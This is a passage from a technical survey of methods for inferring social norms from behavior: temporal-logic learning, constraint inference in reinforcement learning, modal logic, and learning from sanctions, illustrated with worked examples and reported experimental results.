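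The main obstacle for a newcomer to a community is getting the labels, because somebody must already know that a–b–d was a violation. Sanctions can provide some of these labels, but an observer who sees only behavior has no bad examples to give the solver.

### Probabilities over templates

A probabilistic learner doesn't need negative examples if it can account for what else the demonstrator could have done. It starts with a set of candidate formulas, computes how likely the observed behavior would be under each, and favors those that make it most likely. The candidates often come from templates, which keeps the set manageable. Neider and Roy report that Shah and others (2018) used conjunctions of typical temporal properties, which researchers had collected from software specifications.

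The templates "eventually visit __" and "never visit __" are enough for the traveler. Filling the blanks with b, c, d or e gives eight candidates, and only F d and G ¬b are true of both good trips. Suppose the traveler chooses with equal probability among the trips that the true formula allows. F d allows all three trips, so the probability of the two good trips is (1/3)² = 1/9. G ¬b allows two, so the probability is (1/2)² = 1/4. If the candidates were equally probable beforehand, G ¬b now has a probability of 69% and F d 31%. After ten good trips, G ¬b would reach 98%.

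Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's scores, these probabilities reflect the amount of evidence, but they also depend on the templates. If the true norm were "don't go to b next", this learner could not find it and would return G ¬b with high confidence instead. The conjunction F d ∧ G ¬b also allows exactly the same trips as G ¬b, so whether the learner includes reaching d in the norm depends on its prior probabilities, not on the observed trips.

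Vazquez-Chanlatte and others (2018) also infer LTL-like specifications from demonstrations. Before searching, they work out which candidate specifications are stricter versions of others. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, suggest that this step could be a bottleneck when searching all of LTL.

### The tightest formula for good behavior

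Roy and colleagues use only good traces and assume no knowledge of the environment. The smallest formula that fits any set of good traces is "true", which allows everything, while the strictest allows only the traces already seen. They therefore set a maximum size and look for a formula within it that fits all the good traces and is as strict as possible. No other formula within the size limit fits the traces while allowing only part of what the chosen one allows.

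The search starts from the formula "true". A solver proposes another formula that fits the good traces, which replaces the current formula if it is stricter. Otherwise, the algorithm constructs a trace that the proposal allows and the current formula doesn't, and rules out the proposal by treating this trace as a bad example. The search ends when the solver can't find another formula to propose.

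There may be several tightest formulas, and which one the algorithm returns can depend on the order in which the solver proposes them. With a maximum size of 3, both G ¬b and X X d ("be at d in two steps") are tightest formulas for the traveler's good trips. If the solver proposes X X d first, it later rejects G ¬b, perhaps by generating the trip a–c–e–d, which avoids b but takes three steps. The final rule then allows the forbidden trip through b and forbids a harmless detour. A larger maximum can make the rule too specific. With a size of 9, the learner could return a ∧ X((c ∨ e) ∧ X d), which would forbid any new road because it requires the traveler to start at a, go to c or e, and then go to d.

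In one experiment, Roy and colleagues generated 10,000 good traces from each of 12 common LTL patterns and limited formulas to a size of 10. The better of their two algorithms found a formula at least as strict as the original for five of the 12 patterns. To save time, this algorithm considered only invented traces of limited length, so it was not guaranteed to find the strictest formula.

| | Smallest separating formula | Probabilities over templates | Tightest formula |
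|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Good and bad traces | Good traces, templates and the available choices | Good traces and a maximum size |
| Search | A solver tries sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on | Compare how likely each formula makes the behavior | A solver looks for stricter and stricter formulas |
| Output | One formula, with others on request | A probability for each formula | One formula |
| Result for the traveler | G ¬b or X ¬b, among others | G ¬b 69%, F d 31% | G ¬b or X X d, among others |

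### How hard the search is

Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, studied the problem of finding a smallest separating formula when only some LTL operators are available, excluding "until" and negation. For a fixed set of propositions, the problem is NP-complete if the available operators include any of four pairs: "next" with "and", "next" with "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or". In those cases, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A polynomial-time algorithm does exist when the operators include none of these pairs.

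Ordinary norms need the combinations of operators that make learning hard. For example, "after a, go to c next" is G(¬a ∨ X c), which combines "or" with both "always" and "next". *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) included "until" and also found learning NP-complete when formulas may contain any number of operators that join two formulas, such as "and" and "until".

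These are worst-case results, and a learner can still find short norms. Mascle and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that tries every formula in order of size. Its running time grows in proportion to the number and length of the traces, but exponentially with the size of the formula. For a map with five places, their upper bound on the number of formulas is 64,000 for formulas of up to three symbols and about 6.6 trillion for formulas of up to eight. Adding conditions and exceptions to the norm therefore increases this algorithm's running time much more than adding observations does.

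Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, report that exhaustive search becomes impractical not far beyond formulas of size 8. Their program, Bolt, stops searching exhaustively at about that size and uses "and" and "or" to combine the formulas it has already found. It keeps only the most promising combinations, so it no longer guarantees the smallest formula. With a limit of 60 seconds per task, Bolt solved 14,374 of 15,595 benchmark tasks, compared with 11,468 for Scarlet, the previous leading program for ordinary processors. A rival program that runs on graphics processors solved more than Bolt did of the tasks it could handle, but couldn't handle traces of 64 or more steps.

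The improvement is large for one kind of task that resembles norm learning, where the learner must separate a single good trace from bad ones that differ in only a few details. Bolt solved 304 of 500 such tasks, while Scarlet solved 3. But solving a task only requires separating the given traces, which is easier than recovering the rule behind them. Bolt builds large formulas only from small temporal formulas, so it may replace a norm about a long sequence of events with a list of shorter conditions that happen to fit.

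Language models can also produce formulas. Neider and Roy describe several systems that use them to translate requirements from ordinary language into LTL, and *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic reasoning for the same purpose. Translation helps when someone has already stated the rule. For an unstated norm, a language model could suggest candidate formulas from a description of the behavior, and a program could check them against the traces, which is fast even when finding a formula is hard. However, a plausible formula that fits the traces could still be the wrong norm, whether it comes from a language model or a solver.

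### Tasks and duties

Because LTL cannot express obligation or permission, none of these methods can show whether a formula describes a duty, a goal or a mere regularity. F d may mean that travelers must reach d, or only that they want to. Roy and colleagues applied their method to a simulated drone and learned that a change in yaw (the direction it points) always came with a change in roll (its sideways tilt), probably just because of how the aircraft turns.

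A formula learned from examples labeled "good" and "bad" isn't necessarily a norm either. Neider and Gavran used their method to study a protocol by which a group of computers elects a leader. To explain a failure in which different computers commit to different leaders, they put 20 failed runs in the "positive" set and 20 successful runs in the "negative" set. A formula learned from these sets describes the failure, and it becomes a norm only if someone adds that the computers must avoid what it describes.

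Modal logic can directly express the difference between obligation and permission. It evaluates a statement across a set of possible situations, which for norms are the next situations an agent is permitted to enter. The formula □φ means that φ is true in all of them, so φ is obligatory, and ◇φ means that φ is true in at least one, so φ is permitted. Using these operators requires first specifying which next situations are permitted. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) shows how a program can learn this from behavior and written rules.

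### Traffic norms from compliant drivers and one written rule

Sulc gives each possible move a degree of permission between 0 and 1. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light, and the initial values are 1 for waiting longer, 0.9 for driving off after the light turns green, and 0.6 for driving through on red. The written rule is □(red → ¬move), meaning that in every permitted next situation, the car isn't moving if the light is red. Its truth value depends on the move that fits it worst:

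□φ = the minimum, over all next situations, of min(1, 1 − permission + truth of φ)

The first two moves obey the rule and contribute 1. Driving through on red breaks it, so φ is 0 there and the contribution is 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4. The rule is therefore true only to degree 0.4, and training treats the missing 0.6 as an error to reduce. It lowers the permission to drive through on red to about 0.03 and leaves driving on green at 0.9. (The actual calculation uses a smooth approximation of the minimum, so that training can adjust every value.)

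The main experiment simulates a pedestrian crossing. A norm hidden from the learner always allows drivers to wait at the stop line. They may enter the crosswalk only if the light is green, there is no emergency vehicle, and no pedestrian is closer than 3 meters. They may not stop on the crosswalk. The learner saw 300 compliant drivers make about 1,570 moves in total. The simulated pedestrians crossed only on red, so the demonstrations never included a green light with a pedestrian closer than 3 meters. About 81 of the 216 relevant situations never occurred.

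Sulc added one written rule, which forbids being on the crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it. The rule is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't cover a pedestrian standing 1 or 2 meters away. Another requirement, seriality, is that at least one move is always permitted. Without it, a learner could satisfy any rule by forbidding every move, because if no next situation is permitted, □φ is true of every φ and everything is obligatory.

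Sulc compared the full method with three simpler ones on 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norm. The first is a lookup table that permits exactly the moves the demonstrators made. The second is a network trained only on demonstrations, which can generalize to new situations. The third adds the written rule to that network after training, as a filter. The results are averages over five runs.

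| | Lookup table | Demonstrations only | Rule added as a filter | Rule and seriality in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, pedestrian on crosswalk | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Violations flagged, pedestrian at 1–2 m | 100% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Compliant waits flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Compliant drivers flagged | 79% | 38% | 38% | 20% |

The network trained only on demonstrations never flagged a driver who entered the crosswalk on green with a pedestrian on it. The demonstrations included many drivers going on green and none stopping for a pedestrian there. The written rule added the missing prohibition. Seriality then added a permission that no driver had demonstrated, because if the car may not enter the crosswalk, it must be allowed to wait. With the filter alone, the car had no permitted move.

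The full method also extended the prohibition to pedestrians standing nearby, but not reliably. It flagged 29% of those violations on average, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across runs. The lookup table flagged them all, but only because it forbids every move missing from its training data, which is also why it flagged most of the compliant drivers.

Sulc presents the experiment, a small simulation, as an illustration and not a benchmark. A person had to supply the most important prohibition. In situations close to the demonstrations, the lookup table did as well as the full method. The learner also treated a move as forbidden if drivers never made it in a situation they visited, much as Scheutz and Little's learner did in the supermarket. The demonstrators never waited at a green light when the crossing was clear, so none of the methods learned that the norm allows waiting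 there.

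## Inferring prohibitions from the options demonstrators avoid

An option that nobody takes may be forbidden or just bad. The learners built by Sulc and by Scheutz and Little could not tell these cases apart, but other researchers use the demonstrator's goal to do so. If an observer knows what people want to achieve and sees them pass up a good way of achieving it, a prohibition is a plausible explanation. No prohibition is needed to explain why they avoid a poor option.

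### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

An early example is *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* by Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), first presented in 2013. They assume that the agents in a community share a plan library, a collection of standard ways to break a task into smaller tasks. A norm in their system requires or forbids something during a particular task, as in "don't pass through London while traveling".

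The learner starts with a list of every possible obligation and an empty list of prohibitions. It then takes three steps for each observed run:

1. It recognizes the plan by working out which larger tasks the actions belong to, much as a parser works out the grammar of a sentence.
2. It deletes any obligation for those tasks that the agent didn't fulfill, and notes that whatever the agent did is not forbidden.
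3. It generates all the other plans that lead from the same start to the same goal. Anything in them that the agent didn't do becomes a possible prohibition, unless another run shows an agent doing it.

On the traveler's map, the algorithm infers from one trip through c that travelers must visit c and must not enter b. Nine more such trips don't change this result. But a single later trip through b permanently removes both norms, so the algorithm works only if everyone always complies.

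To allow for violations, Oren and Meneguzzi replace the lists with counters. The learner counts how many runs fit each possible norm and how many conflict with it, and keeps the norms whose ratio exceeds a threshold. This takes a lot of memory, because every possible norm needs two counters. A state is a complete list of the facts true at one moment, so 20 yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and each state needs counters for an obligation and a prohibition under every task. Oren and Meneguzzi note that an implementation would have to compress the counters.

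They had tried a simpler version, which ignored the surrounding task, on a simulated road network. It identified the obligations and prohibitions when all drivers complied, but returned many false obligations when given only a few runs. They left a proper evaluation to future work. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues later used plan recognition as a baseline for their Bayesian method.

Counting also ignores how attractive the avoided option was. Suppose the road through b is so long that only one traveler in a hundred would choose it even if it were allowed. The learner then sees about 99 trips that avoid b for every trip that uses it, and infers a prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can produce such false positives.

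### How much an avoided option tells the observer

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the attractiveness of each option into account. They assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward function, and that the demonstrator usually, but not always, chooses well. The probability of a trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

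P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of e^R over all possible trajectories, so the probabilities add up to 1. If the route through b earns 0.405 more reward than the route through c, it is e^0.405 = 1.5 times as likely. An unconstrained traveler therefore takes b on 60% of trips and c on 40%.

A constraint, in this research, is a set of states or actions that the demonstrator must avoid. Adding one removes some trajectories, so Z shrinks and the remaining trajectories become more likely. If the removed trajectories had a total probability of p, the probability of each remaining one is multiplied by 1/(1 − p). For N independent demonstrations that all respect the constraint, the likelihood rises by a factor of

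(1 / (1 − p))^N

If 60% of unconstrained trips would pass through b, ten demonstrations that all avoid it are 2.5^10, or about 9,500, times as likely if b is forbidden as if it is allowed. If only 1% would pass through b, the same ten demonstrations are only 11% more likely if b is forbidden.

| Trips expected through b | Factor after 1 trip avoiding b | After 10 trips | After 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
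| 60% | 2.5 | 9,500 | about 10^40 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 2.9 | 38,000 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |

The probability that the norm exists depends on both these factors and the odds an observer starts from. Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraints are equally probable beforehand, but an observer could start from other odds. If someone initially put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against a prohibition on b, ten trips in the 60% case would shift them to about 9.5 to 1 in favor.

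### Adding one prohibition at a time

Forbidding something that no demonstrator did never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations. The most likely set of constraints therefore forbids everything nobody has been seen to do, which is useless as a norm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the constraint set. Scobee and Sastry instead consider only simple constraints, each on a single state, action or feature of the environment, and add them one at a time.

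In each round, the learner calculates what share of the trips its current model predicts would violate each candidate constraint. It then adds the constraint with the largest share that no demonstration violates. Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, but this greedy method always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

The learner stops when a new constraint no longer brings its predictions much closer to the observed behavior. Scobee and Sastry measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A constraint that removes a share p of the expected trips reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p). Their experiments required a reduction of more than 0.1, so each new constraint had to remove more than 9.5% of the expected trips.

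They chose this rule so that the threshold wouldn't depend on the number of demonstrations, but this makes the rule insensitive to the amount of evidence. In the 60% case, the learner would forbid b after a single trip through c, even though the prohibition makes that trip only 2.5 times as likely. In the 1% case, it wouldn't forbid b even after 1,000 trips that avoid it, although the prohibition would make those trips about 23,000 times as likely. More demonstrations still help, because a permitted option is then less likely to go unused by chance.

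Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid where agents wanted to take short paths from one corner to another. From 100 demonstrations, the learner found constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any agent heading for the goal would make that move anyway. The omission is reasonable for predicting behavior, but a newcomer with a different goal might break the rule without knowing it.

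They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers first learned a reward function from people crossing the empty space, then looked for constraints that would explain the detours. The learner detected the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it as forbidden.

The method doesn't distinguish norms from obstacles. Scobee and Sastry's examples of constraints include both a speed limit and the limited power of a car's engine.

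### Allowing for occasional violations

If even one of the ten travelers goes through b, a strict prohibition on b has zero likelihood, and the learner rejects it. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach by learning a reward penalty for each constraint instead of a strict ban. If the observer expected b on 60% of trips and sees it on 10%, a penalty of about 2.6 units of reward explains the difference. But the same penalty could equally well describe a traveler who dislikes b.

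Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, use "soft" in another sense, for constraints that have to hold only on average. An agent with a soft limit of three units of energy may use four on one trip if it uses two on the next. This approach tolerates noisy measurements and some violations, and they applied it to real highway driving as well as simulations. It suits budgets better than most prohibitions, since stopping at one red light doesn't make up for running another.

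### Neural networks and overly broad bans

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and a model of how actions change them. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements by training a neural network to rate how permissible each action is in each state. Training alternates between two steps. First, a simulated agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraints. Then the network adjusts its ratings to favor what the demonstrator did over what the agent did. Another term in the training objective discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

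In one test, an agent earned points for driving over certain tiles on a track. The demonstrator drove around the track as intended, while an agent that only maximized reward moved back and forth over one tile. In two other tests, simulated robots had to stay out of an area behind them, although moving backward was easier than moving forward. In all three tests, the method reached the demonstrator's level of reward, as did a rival method adapted from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy a demonstrator.

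The methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints from a four-legged robot to two others, one with two legs disabled and one with a different body and task. Only the constraints from their own method allowed the new robots to perform at the level of a demonstrator. The constraints from the imitation method and from a simple classifier led to no violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than they did when ignoring the constraints altogether. A learner can therefore match the demonstrator perfectly in the original task and still have the wrong rule, and a test limited to that task would not reveal the error.

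The network rates each state and action separately, so it cannot represent a rule such as "stay out of d until you have visited c". *ILCL* (2025) extends the approach to temporal-logic constraints and tests whether they transfer to newly generated environments.

### Watching people with different goals

Demonstrations of several tasks can show which avoided places are forbidden. If travelers heading for d never enter b, they may have had no reason to. If travelers heading for places just beyond b also go around it, a prohibition becomes more likely. If some of them go through b, it is probably permitted.

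In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) inferred a shared constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. They generated trajectories that would have scored better on each task's objective than the demonstrated ones, assumed that each must break the constraint, and searched for a forbidden region consistent with all the tasks.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Their method uses a separate simulated agent for each task and searches for one constraint that penalizes these agents as much as possible compared with the demonstrators. They tested it in a maze whose walls the robot could walk through for a penalty, so violations were possible, as they are with a norm. The demonstrations covered ten tasks, each with its own start and end points.

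When the learner used only one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining them didn't work either. Training one network on all ten tasks together recovered approximately the right walls, because each task's demonstrations corrected false prohibitions suggested by the others.

A newcomer may not always see such varied demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) lets the learner choose the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. This is practical when a person is training a robot, but less so when the robot is watching strangers.

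### Generating better alternatives

A learner can also limit false prohibitions by examining alternatives close to the demonstrated behavior. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) randomly vary the actions in short stretches of a demonstration. A model learned from the demonstrations predicts what would have happened. If an altered stretch would have earned more reward, including the reward expected after it ends, the learner treats it as an example of forbidden behavior.

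The justification is a short proof that if the demonstrator did as well as the constraint allows, any stretch of behavior that does better must break the constraint at some point. The proof doesn't show where, so the learner raises the average constraint value over the whole stretch. Zhang and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of the states in these stretches violate the constraint.

In four simulated mazes, the researchers scored each inferred forbidden region by dividing the area it shares with the true region by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 and 0.379 for two rival methods that also received data from agents that might break the constraint. For this comparison, every method had to mark 15% of the maze as forbidden, so the scores measure how well each method locates the forbidden region, but not whether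 it would forbid too much if that share were not fixed.

On five simulated robot tasks, the method had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE, the stronger of the two rivals in the mazes. In the task with the largest reduction, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, and reward fell by about 10%. Reward rose in two tasks and fell in the other three.

### Staying away from the edge

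Even unlimited demonstrations can produce a constraint that is too broad. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, point out that a careful driver avoids hitting a tree and also avoids any position and speed from which a collision is inevitable. A rule against collisions and a rule against entering any of those states would lead to the same driving. They prove that, under idealized conditions, the learner recovers the broader rule. Oren and Meneguzzi had noticed a simple version of this problem. If the only roads to a place are forbidden, their algorithm infers that the place itself is forbidden.

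Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars avoiding the same round obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. The constraint learned from the less agile car covered more states, because that car had to begin turning earlier. Giving this constraint to a more agile car would make it needlessly cautious.

For the same reason, a robot that learned from truck drivers might conclude that a bicycle must start braking 50 meters before a crosswalk. Oren and Meneguzzi considered their version of the problem harmless because compliant agents can't reach the place. That reasoning fails if someone builds a new road or an agent with different abilities arrives. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from agents with different abilities and treating a state as forbidden only if all the learned constraints forbid it.

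### When the observer is wrong about the goal

All the likelihood calculations depend on the reward function. Suppose there is no norm against b, but travelers find b unpleasant, which lowers the reward of the route through it by 5. That route is now 4.595 worse than the route through c instead of 0.405 better, and travelers choose it on 1% of trips. Ten trips that all avoid b are then likely even without a prohibition. But an observer who doesn't know that travelers dislike b still expects them to choose it on 60% of trips, and concludes that the ten trips are 9,500 times as likely with a prohibition as without one. This factor grows with every trip that avoids b, so more demonstrations make the mistake worse.

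*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume they know the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior the reward doesn't. Gaurav and colleagues make the same assumption, and say it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward or doing both. Assuming a known reward is reasonable for a robot whose designers wrote the reward function, but for a newcomer watching people, working out what they want is much of the problem.

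Scobee and Sastry's experiment with volunteers suggests a partial solution, which is to learn the reward from the same people in a setting without the constraint. Travelers who also avoided b before any norm existed probably dislike it. But a newcomer rarely sees a community before it has its norms.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer constraints without knowing the reward function. They first show why ordinary IRL is not a safe substitute for inferring constraints. Suppose a rule allows travelers to use route b, the faster of two routes, on at most half of their trips. A compliant traveler uses it exactly half the time. A reward function can explain this only if it assigns both routes the same reward, but then breaking the rule by using b every time is also optimal.

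The learner also can't always turn the rule into one penalty that applies to everyone. If b saves one traveler 1 minute and another 10 minutes, the second traveler will still use b every time under a penalty worth 1 minute, and the first will never use it under a penalty worth 10 minutes. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the penalty separately for each task.

Lindner and colleagues combine behaviors known to be safe. Suppose one safe driver averages 50 km/h with a 20-meter gap to the car in front, and another averages 70 km/h with a 40-meter gap. If the rules limit averages like these, a driver who spends half the time driving each way is also safe. The learner treats all such mixtures as permitted and everything else as potentially unsafe, because no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. In a driving simulation, the learned constraints led to safe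 driving and also worked for new tasks.

Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to mixtures of old behavior may do very badly at a new task. The method also doesn't identify prohibitions. It would keep a newcomer out of b if no traveler had gone there, whether b was forbidden or nobody had any reason to visit it.

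## Learning norms from sanctions

Someone who watches only what people avoid cannot easily tell a prohibition from a lack of interest. A sanction helps because it shows that somebody objects to something, probably something that just happened. But like the shout at the traveler who enters b, it doesn't show what the offense was.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University defines normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviors and adjust one's own conduct. Most of the methods below focus on attribution and assume that the learner can already detect sanctions. An observer can also learn from sanctions against other people. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that sanctions influence behavior largely by informing everyone who sees or hears about them.

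### Searching the events before a sanction

Savarimuthu and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, treat attribution as a data-mining problem. They adapt association rule mining, a technique for finding things that often occur together, such as products in the same shopping basket. Their algorithm looks for events that often come shortly before a sanction:

1. **Log events.** The agent records what it sees other agents do over a limited period, such as the last 20 time steps. It already knows that yelling and head-shaking are sanctions.
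2. **Cut out windows.** For each sanction, it extracts the last few things the sanctioned agent did.
3. **Count sequences.** It calculates the share of windows that contain each event and discards events below a threshold. It combines the remaining events into sequences of two, applies the threshold again, and continues up to the length of the window.
4. **Ask.** It asks a nearby agent whether each remaining candidate is a norm, and keeps the ones that agent confirms.

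A sequence may contain the same event twice, because a community might tolerate one dropped wrapper but not two.

Suppose the observer has logged six visitors to a park where littering is forbidden:

| Visitor | Last three events | Sanctioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | eat, litter, move | yes |
| Ben | move, eat, litter | yes |
| Cara | eat, litter, eat | yes |
| Dan | litter, eat, litter | yes |
| Eve | eat, move, move | no |
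| Finn | move, eat, move | no |

Eating and littering each occur in all four windows before a sanction, and moving occurs in two. The sequence "eat, litter" occurs in all four, and "litter, eat" in two. A threshold of 75% leaves three candidate norms: bans on eating, on littering, and on littering straight after eating. A threshold of 50% adds bans on moving and on eating straight after littering.

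More sanctions of this kind wouldn't separate the three leading candidates, since people tend to litter when they have just eaten and are holding a wrapper. The cases of Eve and Finn could help, because they ate and nobody objected, but the algorithm uses only the windows that end in a sanction.

How strongly unpunished meals count as evidence against a ban on eating depends on how reliably people punish violations. If people punish a quarter of violations, 20 unpunished meals in a row would have a 0.3% chance of occurring under a ban. If they punish only 5%, the chance is 36%, so the meals are weak evidence. Bayesian methods can include this calculation.

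Savarimuthu and colleagues tested their algorithm in a simulated park with 100 agents, of which 50 never littered, 46 littered and four punished litterers. With a window of three events, one agent found seven candidates at a threshold of 25%, five at 50% and three at 100%. The last three were the same as in the example above, so the agent couldn't distinguish littering from eating even at the strictest threshold.

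The agents therefore depended on asking. They all identified the norm within 91 time steps when they could ask only punishers, and within seven when they could ask anyone who had already learned it. The researchers say the agents don't simply ask for a list of norms at the start because the list might be long and the informant might lie. They concede that an informant can also lie about a single candidate norm, and suggest that an agent could test the candidate by breaking it. Malle and colleagues think nobody would want a robot to run that kind of experiment.

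The simulation also shows how a few agents' preferences can be mistaken for a norm. Its punishers act on personal norms, which others may not share. Four agents in 100 object to littering and 46 litter, so it is doubtful that the community has a norm against littering by Malle and colleagues' definition. A learner that counts sanctions should also count how many different agents impose them.

### Sanctions for something that did not happen

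When someone is sanctioned for violating an obligation, the log doesn't show the cause, because the cause is an action they failed to take. Suppose a customer in a restaurant orders, eats, pays and leaves, and the waiter shouts. None of the customer's actions was wrong, but an algorithm that looks only for prohibitions might conclude that the restaurant forbids paying.

A second algorithm from the same team infers obligations by comparing sanctioned visits with unsanctioned ones. It first finds sequences that often come before a sanction, such as "pay, depart". It then searches the unsanctioned visits for longer sequences that contain the same events in the same order. If it finds "pay, tip, depart", the extra event is the tip, and the candidate norm is that customers must tip after paying. As before, the agent asks another agent to confirm the norm.

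In a simulated restaurant with 25 tipping customers, 21 non-tipping customers and four waiters, tipping was the only candidate in 5% of attempts with a window of one event, 30% with two, 55% with three and 85% with five. With a window of one, the learner missed tipping altogether in 30% of attempts. A window of ten was no better than five, because at most five events came before a sanction. The number of candidates also depended on two thresholds, one for sanctioned visits and one for unsanctioned visits. The algorithm produced nine candidates with both at 100% and 57 with both at 50%.

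The comparison works only if the learner observes some customers complying, and if compliance is the main difference between them and the others. If everyone who tips also thanks the waiter, the algorithm cannot determine which of the two is obligatory.

### Training a classifier on public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) use no explicit rules in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, where they can punish each other with a "zapping" beam. Whenever another agent is in range, zapping it counts as disapproval and not zapping it as approval. All the agents can access a record of these decisions, including what the deciding agent saw just beforehand.

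Each agent uses this record to train a neural network that estimates from a single image the probability p that the group would disapprove. The training error is −log p if the agent in the record zapped, and −log(1 − p) if it didn't. A prediction of 0.9 has an error of 0.11 if there was a zap and 2.3 if there wasn't.

The agents also have a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes. An agent gets a bonus for zapping when its own network estimates the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more, and a penalty for zapping when the estimate is lower. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus. Agents get no direct reward for obeying the norm, but those that obey can expect fewer zaps.

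The researchers used two environments in which agents have to do unpleasant work and also agree on which work to do:

- In Allelopathic Harvest, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each color grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if the group concentrates on one. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant.
- In Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution much more than the other. An agent earns rewards for eating apples but not for cleaning.

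They compared these agents with others that used the same learning algorithm but had no motive to follow the classifier, in 20 runs of the first environment and 10 of the second. Groups with the motive concentrated more on one berry color or one kind of pollution, and earned more reward in total. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry environment and rose in the other, so the benefit must have come from zapping different behavior rather than from punishing less.

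Some groups settled on blue berries, which are nobody's favorite. If early in training agents happen to plant blue and punish others for not doing so, the classifier learns this pattern and the bonus reinforces it.

In the pollution environment, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without the motive, but not as well as agents with a record of everyone's sanctions.

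These agents had an easier attribution problem than the observer in the park, because each agent's color showed what it had last planted or cleaned, and an agent that had just eaten turned gray. The color also made a missing action visible, since gray agents usually weren't working. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier needs such a visual cue, and suggest using short videos instead of single images. The agents were also creating the norm while they learned it, so the experiments don't show how well a newcomer would identify a norm that was already in force.

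### Mistaken, late and missing sanctions

Agents in both environments also zap each other to compete for food. The record does not distinguish these attacks from disapproval, so the classifier learns to predict both. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first pattern it learns may be as simple as "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry".

Malicious or mistaken sanctions also affect the mining algorithm. At a threshold of 100%, a single spiteful shout at someone who hasn't littered removes littering from the list of candidates. A second norm has a similar effect, because if half the shouts are about littering and half about picking flowers, each offense may appear in only about half the windows. A lower threshold solves both problems but lets in more false candidates for the agent to ask about.

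Late sanctions are harder to deal with. Savarimuthu and colleagues give the example of a speeding ticket that arrives two days after the offense, when the speeding is no longer in the agent's history. A longer window would include it, along with many irrelevant events. With three kinds of event and a window of three events, there are 39 possible sequences. With 24 kinds and a window of five, there are about 8.3 million, although the algorithm discards most of them early. An agent could instead record only important events over a longer period, but it would have to know which events are important. Some sanctions are also invisible, as when people quietly think less of someone.

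A lack of sanctions can mean that a norm has disappeared or that everyone obeys it. The mining agents regularly recheck their norms and delete any that they can no longer infer from sanctions. In one simulation of a park with four separate areas, the last punisher left one area at time step 463, and by step 560 nobody there had a norm against littering or eating. In the restaurant simulation, the waiters stopped punishing at step 300, and all the agents had dropped the tipping norm by step 500. The waiters resumed punishing at step 600, and all the agents had the norm again by step 850.

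This flexibility is useful when norms change. But the same procedure would delete a norm that a community follows perfectly, and the agent might then have to be punished to relearn it. Checking whether violations still occur would help, because a lack of sanctions is evidence against a norm only when someone has broken it. Agents can also remember the norms of places they have left. When the simulated agents did this, an average of 77% of them knew the norm of the area they were in, compared with 47% when they didn't.

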